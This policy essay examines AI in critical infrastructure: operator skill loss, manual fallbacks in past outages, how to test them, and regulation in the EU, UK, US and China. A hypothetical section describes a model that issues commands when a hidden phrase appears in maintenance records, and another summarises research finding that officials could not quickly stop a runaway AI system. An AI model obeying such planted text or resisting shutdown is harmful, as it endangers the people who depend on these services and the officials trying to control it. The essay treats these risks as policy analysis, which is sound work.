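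The programmers' scores seemed to depend on how they used AI. Groups that asked only about concepts, or had the assistant explain the code it wrote, averaged 65 to 86 per cent. Groups that left it to write or repair the code averaged 24 to 39 per cent. But each group had only two to seven people, and participants chose their own way of working. The experiment also used GPT-4o, an old model, and measured what people learned in at most 35 minutes rather than whether they lost a skill they already had.

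No published study appears to have measured how well grid, water or air traffic staff work unaided after years of using AI. There has been little to measure in air traffic control. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that existing tools predict conflicts between aircraft but none makes the controller's decisions. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites warnings that controllers could lose skills if they only supervised an AI agent. GridOptions, an early AI tool in a grid control room, suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines and leaves the operators in full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). Regulators therefore still have time to measure staff's unaided skill before AI takes over the work, a measurement Casner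 and colleagues could not make.

### How a better tool can leave a weaker reserve

A company can lose its reserve of skill without being careless. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, modelled an organisation whose staff and AI both check work for errors. Practice costs money, and it adds less when the AI is good. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error, yet they still cut practice as the AI improves. After a long period without interruptions, the model gives these results:

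| Quality of the AI checker | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are simulated, and a "period" could be a week or a year. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors (8.8 per cent) than the one with the worst (15 per cent), but it misses far more during interruptions. A utility could therefore be right to buy a better tool and still be unprepared when the tool fails.

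Retraining after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose staff keep a fraction q of their skill each period, new training takes L periods to have an effect, and the job needs skill K. Staff must then start with skill of K ÷ q^(L−1) to be able to do the job until the training takes effect. With a loss of 10 per cent per period and a delay of four periods, they must start with K ÷ 0.9³, about 37 per cent more skill than the job needs. Removing the AI does not restore lost skill either. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that organisations often expect it to, then find that they lack skilled staff and the unwritten knowledge those staff had.

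Some regulators require practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. The US aviation regulator has been less strict about manual flying. In 2013 it encouraged airlines to let pilots practise, but three years later a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

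### Returning to manual work

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control screens of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and damaged the devices that linked substations to the control rooms. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. The companies had to run parts of their networks with limited remote control for months afterwards.

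In March 2019, ransomware locked computers throughout Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay the ransom and restored its systems from backups. Its smelters mostly kept running with more manual work, but the division that shapes aluminium into parts ran at about half its normal output in the first days. Staff used pen and paper, and some plants brought back retired workers who remembered the old methods, but some production lines still had to stop. The attack cost the company roughly 70 million US dollars.

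The Maasvlakte II container terminal in Rotterdam had no comparable option. Staff operated its ship cranes remotely, and driverless vehicles carried the containers to automated stacks. When the NotPetya malware disabled the computers of the terminal's owner, the Maersk group, in June 2017, the terminal stood idle for days. Bringing back retired dockers would have made little difference, because the vehicles had no driver's seat and the records of what was in the stacks were on the disabled computers.

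In August 2023, an unusual flight plan shut down both the main and the backup systems that process flight plans at NATS, Britain's air traffic service. Stored data covered the next four hours. Staff could enter new plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour instead of about 400, so NATS restricted flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

Equipment seems to have made the most difference. Ukraine's breakers had local controls, and the attackers had not damaged them. A utility that buys valves without handwheels to save money gives up manual operation for decades. But equipment is of little use without enough people in enough places to work it. A company that centralises its control room may no longer have the crews to turn the handwheels it kept. Staff also need records that survive the failure, such as paper network diagrams, order lists and telephone numbers.

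These cases provide less evidence about drills, because the published accounts rarely compare practised and unpractised crews. The dead batteries at the Transelec control building in Chile are better evidence. The company nominally had the right equipment, but a realistic test might have shown that it would not work.

### Seconds to fail, minutes to understand

Some failures happen too fast for even a well-practised crew to stop. The Iberian grid lost about 15 gigawatts of generation within five seconds, according to *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026), while the operators Bainbridge described needed at least 15 minutes to get a feel for their plant. She thought that failures that develop within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against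 building the plant. For slightly slower failures, operators can gain time with a few actions they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

People therefore have to make the most urgent decisions in advance. These include which customers to disconnect first, at what voltage equipment should trip, and what limits an AI controller may never exceed. They also include whether, if the AI stops, equipment should hold its last setting, switch to a simpler local controller or shut down. Someone on every shift needs the authority to disconnect the AI without first finding a manager. Staff can leave other decisions, such as how to restart the system or share out a limited supply, until they understand the fault.

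The time available to take over depends on the equipment as well as the fault. Suppose a town uses 200 cubic metres of water an hour and its pumps stop. Staff take 10 minutes to notice, 45 to reach the pumping station, 30 to understand the fault and 20 to start a pump by hand, a total of 105 minutes. The town's tank must then hold at least 350 cubic metres when the pumps stop. If an AI controller has let the tank fall to 300 cubic metres to save electricity, the town runs out of water 15 minutes before the staff finish, even though they are as skilled as ever. People should therefore also decide the tank's minimum level in advance and build it into the controller's limits.

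### Which skills can society afford to lose?

People have abandoned many skills without harm, but losing a skill is riskier when the technology that replaced it can fail for everyone at once. Few engineers can use a slide rule, which matters little because calculators rarely all fail together, and an engineer whose calculator breaks can borrow another. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because satellites did the job better, but brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam the satellite signals. Jamming can cut off every ship in an area at the same time.

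Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if another checking system remains, if it can safely suspend the service, or if qualified help can arrive in time. A utility can wait a week for repairs to an AI system that plans tree cutting, but not to one that balances the grid. A backup AI model for the grid may fail too, because it may make the same mistakes or depend on the same cloud provider.

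Keeping some human skill through practice need not cancel out the benefit of AI. In Gan and Gan's model, which uses hypothetical numbers, the organisation with the best checker could guarantee finding at least half of all errors during an interruption by spending about 15 per cent more. Its total cost would still be about a third lower than with the middle checker.

AI might also provide some of the practice. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, note that expert grid operators have little time to teach newcomers. They propose AI agents that would let trainees explore a simulated grid without first mastering each piece of software. This is promising because an AI tutor could set thousands of different faults and explain each one, but the proposal does not show that trainees learn to run a grid. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human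 Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, warns that two people can produce the same work with AI while only one of them gains the skill. Trainees should therefore attempt each diagnosis before the AI tutor helps, and take their final test without it.

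Even with AI, simulators let operators rehearse only the faults that a person has thought of or a model has generated. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar faults, and argued that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training because its operators get the least practice.

### How to test a fallback

In a convincing test, a company would disconnect the AI from a real service and leave whoever was on shift to run it. It would also disconnect everything that could fail with the AI, including displays, electronic manuals and telephones that use the same cloud provider. It would have to block access to AI, because asking staff not to use it may not be enough. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

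The test should last longer than the batteries and include a change of shift. Observers would record how long staff took to notice the failure, understand it and restore the service, and compare that time with how long the tank or other reserve would last. They would also measure what share of the normal service the staff could provide, because NATS's procedure worked but handled less than a sixth of the usual traffic.

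In some drills the AI should stay connected and give plausible but wrong advice. Staff who can cope with an outage may still follow a faulty system that appears to be working, as some of Casner's pilots followed a faulty altimeter. Observers have to count false alarms too, because someone who rejects all the AI's advice will catch every error. Gan and Gan calculate that equally skilled staff could find 50 per cent of errors if they wrongly rejected 5 per cent of sound work, or 79 per cent if they were more cautious and wrongly rejected 20 per cent.

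One successful drill proves little. To be 95 per cent confident that its crews would succeed at least nine times in ten, a company needs 29 successes in a row, assuming the drills are independent. A utility with ten crews could run that many in a year if each crew did three. It could start at one pumping station in mild weather, with the normal system ready to resume, then move on to night shifts and several sites at once. If managers consider even the first drill too dangerous, their emergency plan should not count on manual operation.

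## Can public authorities see the risk and act in time?

A drill can show one company that its fallback does not work, but only a public authority is likely to discover that two hundred companies depend on the same AI model, or to make all of them prepare to lose it. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the timing problem such authorities face. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

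Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could reverse at little cost and to keep looking for signs that they had been wrong, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem. Governments can still follow that advice for AI that controls equipment. Few utilities appear to let AI operate pumps or breakers, so requiring them to keep a working fallback would cost little today. In ten years, the same rule might mean refitting handwheels and rehiring crews.

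An authority that wanted to follow Collingridge would need the power to map which services depend on which suppliers, demand tests, order a system shut down or switched to a fallback, and hold someone liable when things go wrong.

### Mapping dependencies

The European Union can see dependence on technology suppliers most clearly in finance. Since 17 January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. *AI Operational Resilience* (2026), a guide for risk managers, calls DORA the most prescriptive framework for AI resilience and notes that the first registers were due by 30 April 2025. European supervisors used them to look for suppliers whose failure would hurt many firms at once. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including the cloud businesses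 of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none that mainly builds AI models.

Power and water companies have no equivalent register. The NIS2 directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, requires medium and large operators in 18 sectors to manage the risks from their suppliers, but not to file a list of them. Governments had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission warned 19 of them that they had not fully done so. A companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, covers all kinds of hazards. It gave governments until July 2026 to identify their critical operators, who then have nine months to assess their risks, including their dependence on other sectors. Many of the first assessments will therefore arrive in 2027.

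In the United Kingdom, financial regulators have had rules for "critical third parties" since January 2025, but they bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers and urged it to start with the big cloud and AI providers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend supervision to data centres, companies that manage other firms' computers, and suppliers that regulators consider critical. The bill passed its second reading in the Commons in January 2026, but most of its duties will not apply until Parliament passes it and ministers write the detailed regulations.

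China has given its authorities broader powers. Since 2021, each sector's regulator has identified "critical information infrastructure" and notified the operators, who must test their security every year and report serious incidents within an hour. The state also reviews purchases of technology that might affect national security. These powers probably let Chinese officials see a problem sooner than European officials can. However, officials need not publish the reports they receive, so outsiders cannot check whether the system works.

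The United States has no national map of AI in infrastructure. New York's inventories, which were due in mid-November, cover only that state. In 2024 PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers that advised the president, recommended a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory to study the weaknesses and strengths of the whole system. Such an observatory could have recorded shared AI suppliers before many utilities depended on them.

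### Demanding tests

A map shows who uses a supplier, but not whether they could manage without it. DORA requires financial firms to have plans for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function, and to test those plans sufficiently. The larger firms must also hire testers to attack their live systems, normally every three years. A bank can meet this requirement and still fail the one on exit plans, because the attacks test whether it can keep out an intruder, not whether it can work without a supplier.

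The EU's AI Act applies more directly to utilities. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must assess the risks, test the system, keep technical records and make it possible for a person to interrupt it. The operator must assign trained people to supervise it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The delay is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because companies will keep installing systems while the authorities work out what to require.

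The AI Act's definition of a safety component is also hard to apply to some systems. The Act gives water-pressure monitoring systems as one example, but a model that schedules pumps to save electricity is harder to classify, although its failure could empty a tank. Suppliers of AI for infrastructure generally assess their own compliance, without an outside body checking the system before it goes on sale.

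Some older American rules are stricter about fallbacks. NERC, the grid reliability body, requires the main grid operators to test every year that their backup can run for at least two continuous hours after they lose their primary control centre. A similar test for the loss of an AI model would be easy to write, although two hours is short when the model might never come back. Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must review their risks and emergency plans every five years, but an AI supplier could release a dozen new models between reviews.

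### Ordering a stop or a fallback

Governments can already stop some models quickly. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make developers restrict or withdraw general-purpose models. Under DORA, EU financial supervisors can also order banks, as a last resort, to suspend their use of a designated supplier.

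A developer that refused to comply, or had lost control of its system, would be harder to deal with. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether American officials could stop a runaway AI system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. Officials might not know where the system was running, and backup power could keep it going, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues also found that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and too little on how to carry out the decision.

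Authorities need different powers to order a fallback than to order a stop. The US energy secretary can issue emergency orders to grid companies once the president has declared a grid security emergency, but the president can declare one only for attacks and geomagnetic storms. A defective AI model that nobody had attacked would not qualify. The secretary can also order power stations to run during a shortage, but that does not help a control room that has lost its software.

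Authorities could avoid part of this problem by setting limits in advance. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue on theoretical grounds that AI systems cope with uncertainty they can represent statistically, but struggle with cascading failures and crises outside their designers' assumptions. They recommend "bounded autonomy", in which the AI acts alone only within set limits and people keep authority over the rest.

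### Making someone pay

Fines are the usual penalty. Under NIS2, the maximum for the most important operators must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The British bill as introduced would allow fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent. China raised its maximum to 10 million yuan, about 1.4 million US dollars, for failures that cause critical systems to lose their main functions. A fine gives a private company a reason to prepare, but when a publicly owned water company pays one, its customers usually bear the cost.

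Fines also go to the state rather than to the people who lost their water. Victims mostly depend on contracts and the courts for compensation, and suppliers write contracts to limit what they owe. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about 500 million US dollars. CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions. If courts uphold such limits, a supplier bears about a hundredth of the harm and has too little reason to prevent it.

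A revised EU law will treat software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim compensation for damage from a defect without proving negligence. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a factory that closed during a power cut would still have to rely on its contract.

### Who would do the work in Washington

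The American approach relies mostly on advice and voluntary help. In December 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the National Security Agency published sensible but non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Cybersecurity Dive summarised its four principles: understand the risks of AI, establish a need for it, govern the models and build in fail-safes. The guidance also advised against letting large language models make safety decisions.

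Small operators need people to help them apply such advice, and CISA has fewer staff to do this. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has lost about a third of its workforce since President Trump returned to office. The administration asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by $495 million, and Congress cut about $300 million. The proposed 2027 budget is roughly $2.49 billion, about 13 per cent below the 2025 level. In late August CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free security assessment, which it described as redundant. James Lewis, a cyber policy researcher, told McKay that many water utilities have about 12 employees, one of whom does cybersecurity in his spare time.

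CISA's acting director has promised hundreds of new staff, but the proposed budget conflicts with that promise. Recruitment will help, though new staff will take time to learn which utilities need them.

Meanwhile the White House has created new structures around the agency. On 29 September it issued an executive order on AI alongside an agreement with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented this as working with companies instead of regulating them. Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult infrastructure providers, AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

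The task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, which was a large part of CISA's job. Yet CISA had no visible role in it at the launch (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later the agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts said the group could struggle without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). An intelligence chief may learn about an attack early, but the engineers at a rural water company are more likely to know and trust the CISA adviser who visited them last year.

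The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), dated 26 November, describes a coordinated programme that includes modernising federal systems. A day earlier, Arcand (2026) reported on its measures in *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* for the conservative site Townhall, including hiring at CISA and work by the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission. Better federal systems would help, but private companies and local governments own most infrastructure.

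Project Lifeline 250 offers practical voluntary help by connecting vulnerable operators with companies that assist them for free. It began with water systems in Texas and then moved to hospitals in South Carolina, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*. Because it relies on donated labour and expands state by state, it will reach some utilities long after others, and the companies can stop when they like.

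### Should governments name AI a critical infrastructure sector?

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026 ARI, an advocacy group, proposed adding AI, with CISA as the lead agency. It argued, using CISA's criteria, that losing the sector would do debilitating harm, that existing rules do not manage sector-wide risks adequately and that the sector would benefit from coordination. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), ARI defines the sector broadly to include models and their weights, evaluation systems, chips, data centres and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

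Designation would give AI companies access to federal threat intelligence, security software and help after an incident, often for free. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told Johnson that CISA is the natural lead because it already manages eight sectors and works across the others. AI companies also face physical threats. Iranian drones have attacked Amazon data centres, and an AI company cannot defend its buildings against a foreign government.

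Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, agreed that frontier models would probably count as critical infrastructure one day, but said they could fit into an existing sector such as information technology. The space and cloud industries have asked for the same status. Hayden also predicted that agencies would fight over who would lead. The Commerce and Treasury departments have already become more prominent in AI security.

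Other objections to designation are stronger. It mainly makes companies eligible for help and does not by itself oblige an AI company to do anything for the utilities that depend on it. Some of the richest companies in the world would be asking for free services from an agency that has just withdrawn free assessments from small water companies. Critical status could strengthen a data centre's claim to electricity during a shortage, or a failing AI company's claim to a rescue. The sector also ranges from chip factories to chatbots, which makes it too varied for one set of rules.

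The EU's approach in finance looks more useful. Under DORA, supervisors designate suppliers that many banks depend on and can then inspect them. An American version could designate any model or cloud service that more than a certain number of utilities use for control, and attach duties to that designation. Congress would have to legislate for this, whereas the executive branch can name a new sector by itself.

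### Carnegie's case for acting now

*Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December 2026, applies Collingridge's reasoning to American infrastructure but draws on more recent experience. Pendleton and colleagues compare AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the security consequences ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think the stakes are now higher, because a faulty AI control system could cut off power or water.

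They mainly recommend building resilience into AI while operators are still adopting it. They want developers and operators to meet the established standards engineers use to reduce the risk of new technology in critical systems. They address this to every branch of the federal government, the states, businesses and non-governmental bodies, and consider much of it relevant to other countries. Waiting would make mistakes "difficult and prohibitively costly" to reverse, partly because AI will gradually replace the workers who could have stepped in.

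Private investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and Pendleton and colleagues argue that this momentum is strong enough to cover the extra cost of resilience. The argument is good for data centres and developers, which receive the money, but weaker for a town's water company, which has to pay for spare pumps and trained staff without receiving any of it, unless a law or contract transfers some of the money to it.

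Kolasky, who co-wrote *Load-Bearing* with two others, made a more specific proposal in *From Code to Concrete*. He called for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems beneath AI so that the failure of one component does not bring down the rest. A data centre's power, cooling and network connections belong on the same map as the utilities that use its models, because a fault in a utility's own grid could cut off its AI.

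Acting early also carries a risk, because the authorities might require the wrong thing. A rule written in 2026 that named particular models or interfaces would soon be out of date, whereas a rule that a town must still have water 48 hours after losing any supplier would make sense however the technology changed.

### A model that has to go by midnight

Suppose a developer learns at six on a Friday evening that anyone who hides a certain phrase in a maintenance record can make one of its models issue commands. The flaw can't be fixed quickly, so the model has to be off by midnight. Two hundred utilities in several countries use it: 140 to plan maintenance, 40 to advise control-room staff and 20 to adjust pumps or batteries directly.

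The developer would know first, but it would have the names of only the users with accounts. Others reach the model through a cloud company or inside a product from an equipment maker, and some of them may not know which model the product contains. The authorities would know less than the developer, and what they could do would depend on the sector and the country.

| | Bank in the EU | Water company in the EU | Water company in the US |
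|---|---|---|---|
| Does a regulator hold a list of its technology suppliers? | Yes, under DORA | No common register | Not nationally; New York has ordered inventories of AI |
| Must it test how it would leave a supplier? | Yes, for critical functions | It must plan for continuity in general | It must have an emergency plan if it serves more than 3,300 people |
| Who could order the model off? | The Commission, or supervisors for their own firms | The Commission | Probably the Commerce Department, if export controls applied |

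Incident-reporting rules would not fill the gap in time. NIS2 gives an operator 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident to send an early warning, and on Friday evening no utility would yet have an incident to report. By the time the first warnings were due, the model would have been off for most of a day, while the town in the earlier example would run out of water in about an hour and a half.

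A developer could turn off a model running on its own computers in minutes, and authorities would not need to issue an order if the developer agreed. Each utility that had downloaded a copy would have to turn off its own. The 140 utilities that use the model for planning would lose a few days' work. The 40 control rooms would lose its advice, but they should be able to manage if their staff had kept in practice at working without it.

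The danger is at the other 20 utilities. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance that its fallback works, there is only a 12 per cent chance that all 20 work, and on average two fail. Neighbouring utilities could probably help two, but they could not help ten that had all bought the same controller with the same faulty fallback.

Real fallbacks may be worse than that. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company. Only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). At that rate, three of the 20 utilities would still be running fully by hand on Sunday night. This underestimates how well utilities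 would cope in one respect, because a utility that lost a model could often return to its older automatic controls. But the survey may also overestimate their ability to run by hand, because managers were describing their own organisations and had not necessarily tried it.

The safest response would be to withdraw the model in stages. The developer would block maintenance records as an input at once and cut off the planners. It would then disconnect each of the 20 controllers once its utility confirmed that the old controls or crews had taken over. If some utilities were not ready by midnight, somebody would have to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of leaving a town without water. None of the laws described above appoints anyone to manage this withdrawal across sectors and borders. Officials could easily order the model shut off everywhere at midnight, which might do more damage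 than the flaw.

The kind of early action Carnegie recommends would help those 20 utilities most. Before signing a contract, a utility can insist on a named contact, a notice period where safety allows, and controls that return to a safe setting without the model. These terms will be much harder to negotiate once the utility depends on the supplier. Kolasky's mapping would shorten the search for indirect users, provided equipment makers had to disclose which models their products contain.

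Small utilities would still need people. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) warns that if employers and governments assume permanent automation is close, training and career paths could collapse and leave too few people for essential work. Price proposes a reserve of critical workers. In this scenario, the reserve would need to include pump and grid operators within driving distance of the affected sites, because specialists in a national office could not reach all twenty on a Friday night.

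### Would the rules make things worse?

Perrow's followers could object that rules also add complexity. In 2023 a US government review counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. Filling in forms during an outage takes engineers away from restoring the service. This is a good reason to cut duplicate reports, and the European Commission has proposed a single place to file incident reports. The objection is much weaker against a register of suppliers, because people compile it beforehand and it saves them time in an emergency.

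Rules can also slow repairs if a company needs approval before changing anything. Regulators can reduce the delay by approving certain types of change in advance. The AI Act partly does this by letting a supplier describe planned changes in its original assessment, so that it need not repeat the assessment when it makes them. An urgent security patch will not always match the plan, so operators also need permission to make such repairs first and explain them afterwards. Regulators would still have to require approval beforehand for a new model version that changes how a pump behaves, even if the supplier calls it a patch.

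The best-founded complaint is that rules favour large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Compliance costing £200,000 a year would add 20 pence to each annual bill at a water company with a million customers, and £40 at one with 5,000. CSET's 2024 workshop identified differences in resources between operators as a problem. NIS2 exempts most small companies, which spares them the cost but leaves their customers with less protection.

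Putting more of the duty on suppliers would help, because an AI company can document its model once for all its customers. Public money could pay for the rest. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* asks Congress to require, or at least strongly encourage, thorough checks of government and civilian networks, and to fund work by vulnerable groups, including local utilities. Keith (2026) reports in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* that experts at a panel in early December also urged closer cooperation between AI developers and infrastructure providers. Cooperation costs less than regulation, but developers will give most attention to their largest customers.

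Industry groups would rather change the incentives. Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, wants a "social contract" that meets the need for security while preserving a market economy. His evidence supports the case for action, since five separately prepared reviews of different sectors all found that AI adoption was outpacing governance. One described a well-funded company whose review boards could not keep up with its own use of AI. If a company with money and good intentions cannot keep up, subsidies alone are unlikely to be enough.

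### What would show that a regime works

An unannounced question would test a regulator better than a count of its fines, forms and strategies, which would reveal little. On an ordinary weekday, someone outside the regulator would name an AI model and give it two hours to list every utility that uses the model, directly or indirectly. Investigators would then compare the answer with the supplier's list. Suppose the regulator names 120 utilities, the supplier names 100, and 80 appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, the true number is about 120 × 100 ÷ 80, or 150. Together the lists contain 140 names, so about ten users are missing from both. Indirect users are likely to be missing from both lists for the same reason, so the real number of missing users would probably be higher.

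The regulator would then arrange for a random sample of those utilities to lose the model for two days, with engineers standing by. It would need a standard to judge them against. PCAST proposed minimum delivery goals for essential services, which for a water company might be a set pressure at every hospital and a set number of litres per household. The useful results would be the share of utilities that met the goal, how long each took to switch over, and whether small utilities did as well as large ones.

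A working regime should also change what people do. If a drill reveals twenty dead batteries, the next one should reveal fewer, and the regulator should be able to name the rule, contract or budget it changed. If a regime has never found a failed fallback, there is reason to doubt that it works. Publishing the results by sector, without naming individual sites, would let voters and customers judge both the regulator and the utilities.
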